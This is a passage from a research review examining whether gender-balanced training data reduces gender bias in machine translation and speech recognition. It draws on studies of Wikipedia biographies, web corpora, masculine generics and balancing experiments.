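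The results don't fit this explanation neatly. French hardly changed, and English reviews sounded considerably more *female* when translated into German. Hovy and colleagues suggest that the English training data may be more unevenly selected than the data in other languages. Another possibility is that German and American customers write reviews differently regardless of gender, and that the programs misclassified some of those differences as signs of gender. The programs weren't very accurate, with F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.66, where random guessing would give about 0.5.

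Some of what they measured may be grammatical gender rather than style. A string of a few characters is long enough to include the ending of "stanca" or "stanco", so an English review by a woman could sound male in Italian just because the system defaulted to masculine forms for her, as translation systems often do.

A balanced result doesn't prove that the system kept each writer's style. If a system made half the women sound like men and half the men sound like women, the overall split would still be 50:50. Balanced training data could similarly move the average style towards women's without making any individual woman sound more like herself.

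A later book chapter, *Gender and Age Bias in Commercial Machine Translation*, reports the same tendency for the same three systems and five languages. This evidence therefore concerns commercial systems from around 2020. Large language models are trained on far more varied text and may behave differently.

The exposure argument also has a problem, because the woman in a training pair wrote or spoke only the source sentence, and a translator wrote the sentence that the system learns to produce. Rabinovich and colleagues found that a writer's gender was easy to detect in original texts but harder to detect in human and machine translations. A system trained on English speeches by women and their French translations would learn to read English from the women, but it would learn to write French from the translators. Exposing it to women's French would require adding text that women originally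 wrote in French. Rabinovich and colleagues instead gave their systems information about the author's gender, which preserved more of the gender signal without lowering general translation quality.

Whether a system should aim for a typically female style is a separate question. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) cautions that translations of women's speech shouldn't necessarily use less assertive words. A translation of a woman's writing needs feminine forms where she refers to herself, but it doesn't need to turn "This is wrong" into "It seems to me that this may be wrong".

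## Equal numbers and unequal descriptions

Even a corpus that mentioned women and men equally often could describe them very differently. Vanmassenhove lists ten short Hungarian sentences with the pronoun "ő", which means both "he" and "she", and the English that Google Translate produced for them. Five translations use "she" and five use "he", but the women are beautiful, sew, cook, raise a child and bake cakes, while the men are clever, read, teach, do research and make a lot of money.

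Two probabilities capture the difference. Quantitative bias is a skew in P(gender), the overall share of each gender among the people a corpus mentions. Qualitative bias is a skew in P(gender | context), the share of each gender given a particular role, trait or topic. In the ten translations, P(she) is 50%, but P(she | cooks) is 100% and P(she | is clever) is zero. (Vanmassenhove makes nearly the same distinction, under the names "coverage bias" and "social bias".)

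### A balanced total with two skewed occupations

Suppose a corpus mentions people 2,000 times, and half of the mentions are feminine because someone balanced it by including every feminine mention twice. The last column shows the corpus before balancing. The numbers are invented.

| | Feminine | Masculine | Feminine share | Feminine share before balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 450 | 50 | 90% | 82% |
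| Engineers | 50 | 450 | 10% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 500 | 500 | 50% | 33% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 33% |

The total is balanced, yet both occupations are split nine to one. This is possible because the overall share is only a weighted average of the shares within each role:

P(feminine) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

If every role were evenly split by gender, the total would be even, but many other combinations would produce the same total. An even total therefore doesn't show how each role is split.

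Balancing helped with engineers, raising their feminine share from 5% to 10%, but it also increased the female majority among nurses. Doubling the feminine mentions doubles the ratio of women to men in every role, so nurses went from 4.5 women per man to 9, and engineers from 18 men per woman to 9. No single weight for all feminine mentions can balance both roles. Counting each feminine mention in the original corpus 18 times would give equal numbers of female and male engineers, but 81 female nurses for every male one.

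New text could avoid this problem if it mentioned enough female engineers and male nurses. Whether it does depends on how people write about women and men.

The same caution applies to feminine forms in a system's output. Cho and colleagues (2019), as described by Savoldi and colleagues, had systems translate Korean sentences about occupations and traits into English. Some of the feminine pronouns in the translations came from stereotyped words like "hairdresser".

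### How biographies describe women and men

Wikipedia is a convenient place to study gender portrayal because each biography is about one person whose gender is usually known. It is also a source of training text, and researchers have fine-tuned translation systems on gender-balanced sentences from it. Only 18.51% of its English biographies are about women, according to a figure cited in *Survival of the Notable* (2024).

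In *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015) studied who gets a Wikipedia article separately from what the article says. They looked up the people on three lists of notable people in six language editions. The lists contained far more men than women. Women on them were slightly more likely than men to have an article, but the difference wasn't significant. They then trained a program to guess a person's gender from the words in the article, and had native speakers sort the 150 words in each language that were most useful for guessing. Between 23% and 32% of the words that pointed to a woman concerned family, romantic relationships or gender itself, compared with between 0% and 4% of the words that pointed to a man.

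Some of those words are weak evidence of unequal description. "Husband" was 9.2 times as common in English articles about women as in those about men, but an article about a married man would normally say "wife". "Divorced" is a fairer test because it applies to both spouses. It and related words were 4.4 times as common in English articles about women, and 4.2 to 4.8 times as common in the other five languages.

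These ratios let us estimate the effect of equal numbers. The longest list led to 12,685 articles about women and 96,796 about men. The table applies the English ratios to those totals, then weights the women's articles more heavily so that both genders count equally.

| Articles containing | Relative frequency | Share about women now | Share about women after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any words | – | 12% | 50% |
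| "Divorced", "divorce" | 4.4 times as common for women | 37% | 81% |
| "Child" | 3.0 times as common for women | 28% | 75% |
| "Baseball" | 11.5 times as common for men | 1% | 8% |

Women's share rises in every row, including the one for baseball. But divorce changes from a topic found mostly in articles about men to one found mostly in articles about women. A French translation of "divorced" has to be either masculine ("divorcé") or feminine ("divorcée"). Before balancing, a system that always picked the more common gender would have used the masculine for both divorced people and baseball players. After balancing, it would use the feminine for divorced people and still use the masculine for baseball players, replacing a masculine default with a stereotype. Real systems don't follow the majority so strictly, but the shares they learn from would have moved in that direction.

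### Comparing women and men in the same occupation

A difference in vocabulary may only show that the women and men in a corpus do different jobs. Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, addressed this by pairing articles about women with similar articles about men. They collected 444,045 English articles about living people and, for each woman, looked for the man whose Wikipedia categories were most like hers. Sharing a rare category such as "American short story writers" counted for more than sharing a common one such as "Living people". An American actress might be paired with an American actor. This produced 64,828 pairs, and the same man could appear in up to ten of them.

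Before the pairing, "season", "League" and "club" were among the words most typical of articles about men. Afterwards, words such as "himself" and "wife" replaced them, while "women", "husband" and "female" were typical of articles about women. The sports words therefore mostly reflected who was an athlete. Since "wife" was typical of the men's articles and "husband" of the women's, these lists don't prove that the articles dwell more on women's marriages.

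Other differences remained. The women's articles were shorter, averaging 669 words against 792 for the men's, and were available in fewer languages (5.4 against 6.1). They were also about a year and a half newer and had fewer edits, which may explain part of the gap in length.

Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, looked more closely at the life events described in the articles. They collected the "Career" and "Personal Life" sections of articles about celebrities in eight occupations, and compared equal numbers of women and men within each occupation. They used a program to pick out words for events, such as "election" or "wedding", and ranked these words by how much more often they occurred for one gender than the other.

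In five of the eight occupations, the five events most typical of women's *career* sections included a marriage, a wedding or a divorce. None of the men's lists included any of these, and the list for male writers included arguing, elections and protests. The women's lists without such events were those for artists, chefs and musicians, but two of these comparisons used small samples, with career sections for only 30 male artists and 39 female musicians. These rankings show where the descriptions differ most, but not how large the differences are.

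One of their examples is the marriage of the actress Loretta Young and the actor Grant Withers, who eloped in 1930, when she was 17 and he was 26. The marriage was annulled a year later. The story appeared under "Career" in Young's article and under "Personal Life" in Withers's.

Of the Wikipedia studies, Sun and Peng's comes closest to testing whether equal numbers produce equal descriptions, and the descriptions still differed. But Sun and Peng equalised the numbers of men and women being described, not the numbers writing.

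### Tone, and who does the writing

Differences in tone seem to be smaller than differences in topic. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) tested a theory that people describe the strengths of their own group in general terms ("she is brilliant") and those of outsiders in more specific ones ("she solved the problem"). The study counted adjectives as general terms in the opening sections of English biographies. Positive words were almost 9% more likely to be adjectives when the biography was about a man, and negative words were 1.6% more likely to be adjectives when it was about a woman. These effects are very small, although they remained after controlling for profession and century of birth.

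The same study suggests that portrayal can change. In biographies of people born before 1900, the phrase most typical of women was "her husband", and words about family, relationships and gender were significantly more prominent for women than for men. Among people born later, the difference in these topics was not statistically significant.

Two other studies found differences in tone or emphasis without pairing people by occupation. *Wikigender* (Bolón Brun and Gullón Altés, 2022) found that editors used more subjective adjectives for women. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) reports more sex-related content in women's biographies and more content about thinking in men's.

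None of these comparisons separates text written by women from text written by men. Most Wikipedia editors are men, and in 2015 Wagner and colleagues suggested that this imbalance and the way the media portray women were likely reasons for the emphasis on marriage. If they are right, balancing speakers could improve the descriptions as well as the numbers. But the theory about groups doesn't guarantee this. A year later, Wagner and colleagues noted that women may also share a society's low expectations of women in some fields.

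### Women and men in a web corpus

Biographies are only a small part of what translation systems learn from. ParaCrawl, a much larger collection, consists of text and translations from the web. In *Automated translation is hopelessly sexist, but don't blame the algorithm*, written for AlgorithmWatch, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril searched the collection's French–English part. Of more than 100 million phrases, about a million contained "homme" (man) and 900,000 contained "femme" (woman). By that measure the corpus is close to balanced, but female members of parliament and female ministers appeared only a fifth as often as male ones.

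When Kayser-Bril was writing, two in five members of the French parliament and half of the government's ministers were women. If mentions had matched those shares, female members would have appeared two-thirds as often as male members, and female ministers as often as male ministers.

Both parts of the comparison are rough. "Femme" also means "wife", and "homme" occurs in "droits de l'homme", the usual French term for human rights, so the near-equal totals don't show that the corpus mentions women and men about equally. Web text also includes older pages, from when fewer women held office, and "le ministre" can mean whoever holds the post, so the corpus may under-report women in office less than these figures suggest. Even so, the search illustrates how overall counts can be nearly equal while the counts for a particular role are very unequal.

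Additional mentions of women can also portray them badly. Kayser-Bril found 228 phrases containing "beurette", a slang word for a young Arab woman, and 222 of them obviously came from pornographic websites. All 228 would count towards the feminine total. People involved in ParaCrawl replied that auditors had found nothing offensive in a sample of 2,100 sentences, and that a model trained on the corpus had done better than others in a test of gender translation. Their reply is compatible with Kayser-Bril's finding, because a random sample of that size is unlikely to contain a rare word, and a test of accuracy doesn't measure how a corpus portrays people.

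### "Doctor" and "woman doctor"

Romaine's corpus search found 155 explicitly female doctors and 14 explicitly male ones, so women make up 92% of the doctors whose gender these phrases state. Writers probably expected a doctor to be a man and mentioned gender mainly when the doctor wasn't, which makes the counts a poor guide to how many doctors were women. Linguists call the form with the added gender word marked and the plain form unmarked.

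Luisa Gillies found an even more lopsided pattern in a collection of texts about British India, where "lady doctor" appears 85 times and "male doctor" once. The habit extends beyond English and beyond occupations. Savoldi and colleagues give the Turkish example of "çocuk" (child) and "kız çocuğu" (girl child). They also note that Danish speakers tend to use "han" (he) for judges in general, although the noun "dommer" (judge) fits either gender.

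People write "male doctor" when the doctor's gender matters, for example in advice about intimate examinations. Language Log's *Women modifiers* therefore treats the imbalance as a fact about society rather than English syntax. A rise in phrases like "woman engineer" might even mean that more women were becoming engineers.

In English-Spanish training data, the marked phrase "the woman doctor" would appear opposite "la doctora", and plain "the doctor" often opposite "el doctor". From such pairs, a system could learn to connect the feminine with the word "woman" and keep translating plain "doctor" as masculine. Adding marked phrases raises the number of feminine forms in the corpus, but it may do little to improve the translation of a sentence like "The doctor said she was late", where only a pronoun shows the gender.

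### Pairs of words that don't match

A feminine form can also imply a lower status than its masculine partner, which linguists call semantic derogation. Savoldi and colleagues cite French "couturier", a fashion designer, and "couturière", a seamstress. English has "governor" and "governess". Robin Lakoff's *Language and woman's place* examines other uneven pairs, including "master" and "mistress".

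In a count of grammatical forms, "couturier" and "couturière" are a balanced pair, but some readers take the feminine noun to mean a seamstress. A system that correctly recognised a famous designer as a woman and called her a "couturière" might therefore demote her in those readers' eyes, even though the translation would be scored as correct for gender.

Status can differ between whole occupations too. Savoldi and colleagues describe a study in which Gonen and Webster (2020) collected natural English sentences that left a person's gender unspecified and had them machine-translated into Russian, Spanish, German and French. The systems tended to use masculine forms for lecturers and feminine forms for teachers. Equal numbers of lecturers and teachers would then produce equal numbers of masculine and feminine forms, but the men would have the more prestigious job.

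### Masculine generics

Women use masculine generics too, such as "les députés" for all members of the French parliament, so replacing some of the men's speeches with women's leaves most of these forms in the training data.

Listeners don't always hear masculine forms as neutral, even when speakers intend them that way. Gygax and colleagues tested this in 2008 with English, French and German speakers. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as social workers or beauticians, then judged whether a second sentence mentioning women or men in the group was a possible continuation. English speakers' judgments followed occupational stereotypes. French and German speakers, who read masculine plurals, leaned towards men even for occupations such as beautician. In a 2017 French survey, people asked to name a celebrity chose women more often when the question used inclusive or neutral wording.

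Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, a study presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, measured how often language models use masculine generics in ordinary French answers. They built a database of 16,652 French nouns for people and removed prompts that referred to particular individuals. Six models then answered 10,000 general prompts without masculine generics and 4,556 prompts that contained them. A program looked for the nouns in the answers, and GPT-4o mini checked that they really referred to people. ("Facteur", for instance, can mean either a postman or a factor.)

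On average, 27.57% of the answers to the first group of prompts contained a masculine generic, compared with 78.55% for the second. The first figure is lower partly because some answers mentioned no people. Among answers that did mention people, roughly 69% to 76% contained a masculine generic even when the prompt had none.

Doyen and Todirascu also compared the models with two sets of human-written answers. The table covers prompts without masculine generics and shows each kind of word as a share of all nouns that refer to people.

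| | Masculine generics | Inclusive forms | Neutral nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 54–59% | 0.1–0.8% | 15–18% |
| Answers from a volunteer-written chatbot dataset | 65% | 0.8% | 19% |
| Answers by French Wikipedia users | 61% | 0.4% | 15% |

Inclusive forms name both genders, such as "il ou elle" (he or she), or use new pronouns such as "iel". Neutral nouns, mainly "personne", can refer to anyone. By this measure, the models used slightly fewer masculine generics than people did. But the chatbot dataset had the smallest share of *answers* with a masculine generic, so neither people nor models did consistently better.

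The models were small or older, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, and they wrote French rather than translating into it. The study also didn't record the gender of the people who wrote the answers, and women may use fewer masculine generics than men. But inclusive forms made up less than 1% of the nouns in both human collections, so even if women had written all of them, doubling the amount of women's text would add very few more. A larger increase would require people to write or translate differently.

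### Do the descriptions simply mirror the world?

One could argue that these differences are not a fault in the data, because most nurses are women and most professional baseball players are men, so a corpus that describes them that way is accurate.

This is right for some associations. When Field and colleagues compared people with similar careers, the sports words largely disappeared from the list of words typical of men. The 2015 study by Wagner and colleagues also offers some support. They ranked the six languages by how unequal the countries that speak them are, and compared that ranking with the rankings for bias on Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.89 for who has an article but only 0.09 for the words used in the articles, which suggests that the wording depends on something other than the country's inequality. With just six languages, neither figure is very reliable.

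The different treatment of Loretta Young and Grant Withers's marriage is harder to explain as a reflection of society, since both articles describe the same event and an editor decides whether it belongs under career or personal life. The shortage of female ministers in ParaCrawl also doesn't match the French government of the time, even allowing for the rough count. Translation systems can make the imbalance worse. When Prates and colleagues translated sentences about occupations from 12 genderless languages into English in 2018, feminine pronouns were rarer than US employment figures would predict.

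Even an accurate statistic about nurses is a poor guide to a particular nurse, and it is irrelevant when the source says "he".

Not every association needs correcting. Savoldi and colleagues quote the researcher Su Lin Blodgett's warning that a correlation isn't undesirable merely because it exists, and suggest checking whether it leads to a harm, such as a demeaning portrayal or worse service for one group. By that standard, a corpus needs enough mentions of female baseball players for a system to learn the feminine forms and use them when the sentence contains "she", but it doesn't need to mention female and male players equally often.

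## Experiments that balanced the data

In a simple, direct test of speaker balancing, researchers would train two translation systems on equal amounts of data, with women saying 30% of the sentences in one dataset and 50% in the other. They would give neither system any other information about gender, then compare the gender-marked forms in the translations. A search of the literature found no such experiment, though one may exist. The closest experiments balanced something else, measured something else or changed several things at once.

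| What the researchers balanced | What they measured | What the result can show about speaker balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers, in systems that also received a gender tag | Gender-marked forms in translations | A good deal, except that the tag and the balance changed together |
| People described in biographies | Gender of occupations in translations | Whether equal numbers remove stereotypes, whoever is speaking |
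| Voices in recordings | Transcription errors or general translation quality | Whether a system understands women as well as men |
| Images, or sentences in an artificial language | Links between gender and other features | Whether equal numbers prevent bias in general |

### Balanced speakers with a gender tag

Gaido and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) their speech translation system on a smaller set of data, TED talks balanced by speaker gender. They balanced the data for one version by discarding some of the men's segments and for another by repeating the women's. Both versions also received a gender tag. The table shows gender accuracy for words that refer to the speaker.

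| | Italian, feminine | Italian, masculine | French, feminine | French, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, no tag | 34% | 80% | 32% | 80% |
| Tag, some men's segments discarded | 69% | 61% | 69% | 70% |
| Tag, women's segments repeated | 70% | 64% | 66% | 75% |

Accuracy on feminine words doubled, and it made little difference whether the researchers discarded men's segments or repeated women's. But they didn't train a tagged system on the original 70:30 split, so these figures don't separate the effect of balancing the data from the effect of the tag.

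In another test, which offers a hint, they gave the wrong tag to the system with repeated segments, to imitate people whose voices don't match their gender. Converting the accuracy figures to the share of words that came out feminine makes the results easier to compare.

| Share of words in the feminine | Italian, woman's voice | Italian, man's voice | French, woman's voice | French, man's voice |
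|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, no tag | 34% | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| Feminine tag | 70% | 46% | 66% | 45% |
| Masculine tag | 62% | 36% | 44% | 25% |

Even when the tag was masculine, the system used feminine forms for women's voices more often than the original system did. Something other than the tag must have caused this increase, and the equal numbers of women's and men's segments are a plausible explanation. Gaido and colleagues suggest that the random starting values of the tags also contributed, by disrupting the original system's tendency to use masculine forms. Men's voices got more feminine forms too, so some of the change was a general shift towards feminine forms.

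They also built two systems without tags, fine-tuning one only on women's talks and the other only on men's. This changes only the speakers, though it doesn't balance them. The system fine-tuned on women's talks got 80% of women's feminine words right in Italian and 79% in French, so adding women's speech can have a large effect on how a system translates women who talk about themselves. About a fifth of the words still came out masculine, even though every speaker in the fine-tuning data was a woman. The system started from the original one, and fine-tuning hadn't fully removed the original's masculine default.

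In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned on data with equal shares of women and men, but they corrected the translations at the same time and didn't test the effect of balancing separately.

### Balanced biographies

Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, balanced the gender of the people described rather than of the speakers. They used a program that finds matching English and Spanish sentences in Wikipedia biographies to collect about 27,000 sentences from biographies of women and 47,000 from biographies of men. They discarded sentences from the men's biographies until the numbers were equal, leaving 54,000 in total. They then fine-tuned a system trained on two million Europarl sentence pairs, using the biographies either alone or mixed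 with some of the Europarl data, and tested it on WinoMT. The table shows how often each English–Spanish system gave the correct gender.

| | All sentences | Stereotypical roles | Counter-stereotypical roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl only | 46.6% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| Europarl and biographies together from the start | 47.3% | 56.2% | 39.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 48.3% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
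| Fine-tuned on biographies and 40% of Europarl | 49.0% | 59.0% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies and all of Europarl | 49.8% | 66.3% | 44.5% |

The system fine-tuned on everything was the most accurate overall. Its F1 score for women rose from 31.3 to 41.7 while the score for men stayed the same, so the gap between men and women fell from 28.5 points to 18.2. But nearly all of the improvement came from stereotypical roles, where the F1 score for women rose from 35.9 to 62.0. In counter-stereotypical roles, it fell from 28.2 to 26.3. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical roles grew from 9 points to 22.

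One would expect this if the balanced biographies still described women and men in different occupations. Costa-jussà and de Jorge didn't count the occupations, but they wrote that the next step would be to give both genders the same distribution of professions by adding copies of the sentences with the gender swapped.

They also looked for stereotypes in the biographies directly, using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, computed so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers took words with a known stereotype, such as "diet" (female) and "hero" (male), and had a program sort them into two groups by their embeddings alone. The groups matched the stereotypes for 68% of the words from the balanced biographies and 78% of those from Europarl, where random sorting would give about 50%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because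 the biographies are a much smaller collection and contained only 263 of the 1,000 test words. Still, the 68% suggests that words kept their gender associations in a text that was half about women.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to balance, because Costa-jussà and de Jorge don't report results for the same system fine-tuned on all 74,000 sentences, with men still in the majority. Biographies contain many more sentences about individual people and their jobs than parliamentary debates do, so even an unbalanced set might have helped. The order of training mattered too. The system trained on Europarl and the biographies together from the start had the same text as the most accurate system, but scored 10 points lower on stereotypical roles. All these scores are low by current standards.

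Balancing the biographies didn't harm overall translation quality. On news articles translated into Spanish, the BLEU score rose from 26.9 to between 27.5 and 28.8 after fine-tuning.

Before training their systems, Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues (2021), in *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation*, altered the main training data by discarding data, repeating data or adding counterfactual examples, which are copies of training pairs with only the gender changed. All the resulting systems translated much worse in general than one trained on the original data, and most also did worse on measures of gender bias. So balancing data can fail to make output any fairer. Where they discarded data, though, the loss of training material may have caused some of the decline.

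### Balanced voices

In *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems*, Zanon Boito, Besacier and colleagues (2022) tested gender balance in pre-training, an earlier stage in which many speech systems learn general patterns of speech from recordings without transcripts. They compared models pre-trained on roughly 1,000 hours of French speech from women only, from men only, or from both in nearly equal amounts. They used each model to build systems that translate French speech into text in three languages. The table shows the BLEU scores.

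| Voices in pre-training | Into English | Into Spanish | Into Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 14.97 | 15.81 | 10.55 |
| Men only | 15.99 | 16.07 | 12.01 |
| Women and men | 13.25 | 13.69 | 8.96 |

The model with balanced pre-training gave the worst translations into every language, for both women and men. Balancing also did not reliably narrow the gap between women's and men's scores. For English, the gap was 11% with the balanced model and 1% with the men-only model.

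These results are too limited to show that balanced voices are harmful. The test recordings came from only ten speakers, four of them women, and the researchers trained each system once. Women's speech scored higher than men's when translated into English but lower when translated into Portuguese, even though the recordings were the same, so the target language or the later training must have affected the gap. That later training was unbalanced, with 26 hours of men's speech and 18 of women's for English. Gender errors also barely affect BLEU scores, so the scores can't show whether any of the systems used more feminine forms.

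Other experiments with balanced voices tested speech recognition, which is usually measured by word error rate. This is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. If a program correctly transcribes a woman saying "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", its error rate is 0%. The transcript would be the same for a man, so the program doesn't have to choose a gender. A translation system could still turn that transcript into the Italian "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai", with both gender-marked words in the masculine.

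Error rates are more relevant to whether a system works equally well for women and men. If it transcribes women's speech less accurately, translations of that speech will contain more mistakes of every kind. Transcripts in languages like French contain gendered endings, but a wrong ending counts the same as any other wrong word. In a 20-word sentence, it would add five percentage points to the error rate whether or not it changed the gender given to the speaker.

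ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, made the most detailed comparison of different mixes. They fine-tuned Whisper small, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, on 11 sets of recordings from the audiobook collection Librispeech. Each set had 2,671 recordings, and the share read by women rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The gap in the table is the error rate for men minus the rate for women, so a negative number means the model did worse on women.

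| Women's share of training recordings | Error rate, women | Error rate, men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | −2.62 |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | −0.06 |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | 1.47 |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | 0.46 |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | 0.79 |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | −0.78 |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | 0.44 |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | 0.09 |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | 0.19 |
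| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | 1.26 |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | 1.89 |

The gap was 0.44 points with an equal split, 0.09 with 60% women, and 0.06 in the other direction with no women. ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that around 60–70% women gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and that the relationship between gender ratio and performance is complex.

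A simpler explanation is that much of the variation is noise. It's hard to see why a model fine-tuned only on men would perform about equally well on women and men, while one fine-tuned on 10% women would do clearly better on women. Women's error rate was also lower with no women in the fine-tuning data than with 80% or 90%. In a straight line fitted to the 11 results, the error rate rises by only about 0.15 points for women as their share of the data goes from 0% to 100%, and by about one point for men. The test included only 33 speakers, 17 women and 16 men, so a few people who were hard to understand could shift the averages noticeably.

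The table clearly shows that fine-tuning on any mix greatly reduced the original gap of 2.62 points. Even fine-tuning on recordings of men alone cut women's error rate by more than three points. Whisper's original training data already included many voices, and the improvement seems to have come more from training on audiobooks than from training on women's voices.

*Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021) gives a better idea of how much error rates can vary by chance. The researchers trained a speech recogniser from scratch on Librispeech, using 3,816 recordings each time. The overall error rate was 9.7% when women read 30% of the recordings, 10.2% when they read 50%, and 9.0% when they read 70%. The differences weren't statistically significant.

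The researchers then kept the split at 50:50 and changed only which women and men were in the training data. Two such sets produced significantly different error rates, 9.3% and 7.7%. With one set, the system did significantly worse on women than on men (10.2% against 8.1%). With the other, it also did worse on women, but the difference was not significant by the study's strict standard. Retraining on the same recordings with different random starting values made no significant difference, so the choice of speakers seems to have mattered more than randomness in training.

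That choice changed the overall error rate by 1.7 points, which is larger than all but one of the gaps between women and men in the 11 mixes. An experiment that tries each mix only once therefore can't show whether 60% women is really better than 50%. Many different datasets also have equal numbers of women and men, and some of them produce a larger gap than others.

### Balanced images and artificial French

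Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested equal numbers more strictly in image recognition. For *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, they used one collection of photographs labelled with objects and another labelled with actions, such as cooking. They discarded pictures until women and men appeared about equally often with each label, not just overall, which is like balancing women and men separately among nurses and among engineers.

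To measure the bias that remained, they trained a program to predict whether a picture showed a woman or a man without access to the picture itself. The program used either the picture's correct labels or a recognition model's output for the picture. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the program predicted gender more accurately from the model's output than from the labels, after an adjustment for the model's ordinary mistakes, the model had amplified the bias.

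| How often the program guessed gender correctly | Objects, original | Objects, balanced | Actions, original | Actions, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| From the labels, with as many errors as the model made | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| From the model's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

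Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, but gender could still be inferred from the models' predictions. Wang and colleagues think this happened because pictures contain many unlabelled things. If children appear with women more often than with men, a model may learn to connect children with cooking, and then predict cooking more often for pictures of women. Sentences have similar unlabelled features. A corpus could mention equal numbers of female and male doctors but describe more of the women as kind or young, and a translation system might use those adjectives to choose a gender.

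Part of the amplification may come from the way it was measured. The guessing program received plain yes-or-no labels in one case and the model's detailed scores in the other, and detailed scores can carry traces of gender that never affect which label the model chooses. Balancing did reduce how much the output revealed about gender, especially for objects. But it left only 6,156 of the 22,826 object pictures, and the models recognised objects less accurately as a result.

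Conti and Wisniewski (2023), in *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, removed hidden features by generating artificial training data. Their program combined French words using simple grammatical rules, without regard to meaning, so the text could not carry stereotypes. They made five versions, in which between 50% and 10% of the noun phrases were feminine, and trained 20 small language models on each. Every version also contained nouns that never appeared with a clue to their gender. A separate program, called a probe, then classified these nouns as feminine or masculine based on each model's internal representations of them.

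They scored each model's bias as

bias = 2 × (share of nouns that the probe assigned to the majority gender) − 1

A score of 0 means an even split, 1 means that the model gave every noun the majority gender, and −1 means that it gave every noun the minority gender. The scores varied widely among models trained on the same version of the data, including the balanced one, and the gender mix had little effect on them. Some models favoured the majority gender and others the minority. If the data determined the bias, models trained on equal numbers would have scored close to 0, and the scores would have risen as feminine phrases became rarer. Conti and Wisniewski suggest that the examples that happen to come early in training may have a lasting influence.

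Another experiment used nouns that can be either gender, like "artiste". When 75% of a noun's gendered uses in training were feminine, the probe classified it as feminine only 61% of the time in sentences with no clue to its gender, so the models had weakened the imbalance rather than amplified it. When the sentence contained a clue, such as "une", the probe was almost always right, whatever the gender mix in training.

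These results support the claim that equal numbers don't ensure an unbiased model, but they don't explain the masculine default. Some of the artificial models leaned masculine and others feminine, while translation systems nearly always lean masculine, so something in real text or training must consistently favour the masculine. The models were also tiny, with 10,000 training sentences each, and the probe measured what they had stored rather than what they would output. Full-sized systems can also differ greatly when trained on the same corpus. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, which tested two kinds of speech translation system trained only on MuST-C, one kind got 77–81% of the feminine forms for women speakers right and the other got 39–50%.

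### What balancing improved

The clearest benefit came from including both genders at all. When Garnerin and colleagues trained their speech recogniser only on men, its error rate was 14.7% for women and 9.1% for men. With 30% women in the training data, the rate for women fell to 10.9%, although the training set was also larger. A recogniser trained only on women had the same 10.9% error rate for women.

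Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Speak Too Fast*, found much the same in pre-training. They pre-trained two kinds of speech model on 100 hours of audio, using seven gender mixes from all women to all men, with at least three different samples of each mix. They tested the models on five tasks, including recognising speech sounds, identifying speakers and detecting emotions, but not translation. Balanced data generally gave the best results and single-gender data the worst, but models trained with only 10–20% of the other gender performed as well as the balanced ones, and sometimes better.

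Zanon Boito and colleagues also got better results from mixed voices when they kept updating the pre-trained model during training on French transcription. The error rate was 14.3% after balanced pre-training, compared with 19.5% after pre-training on women and 19.9% after pre-training on men. Results improved for both women and men, so pre-training on men's voices seems to have helped the system transcribe women's speech, and vice versa.

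Europarl and the TED talks contain about 30% women, so if translation systems behave like these speech models, they already have most of this benefit. But choosing a feminine ending is a different task from recognising a woman's speech. A recogniser can learn the sound of "born" from speakers of either gender, while a translation system's training data will rarely contain "nata" for "I was born" unless women say it. This may be why fine-tuning on women's talks made a large difference to the Italian and French systems, even though adding women's voices did little for speech recognition.

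Balancing also worked better in combination with other methods. Wang and colleagues trained image models to make gender harder for a second program to detect from their output. This reduced the second program's correct guesses to 64.9% on the original object pictures and to 54.9%, close to chance, on the balanced ones. However, the model was worse at recognising objects on the balanced pictures, with an F1 score of 39.0 compared with 52.5 on the original ones.

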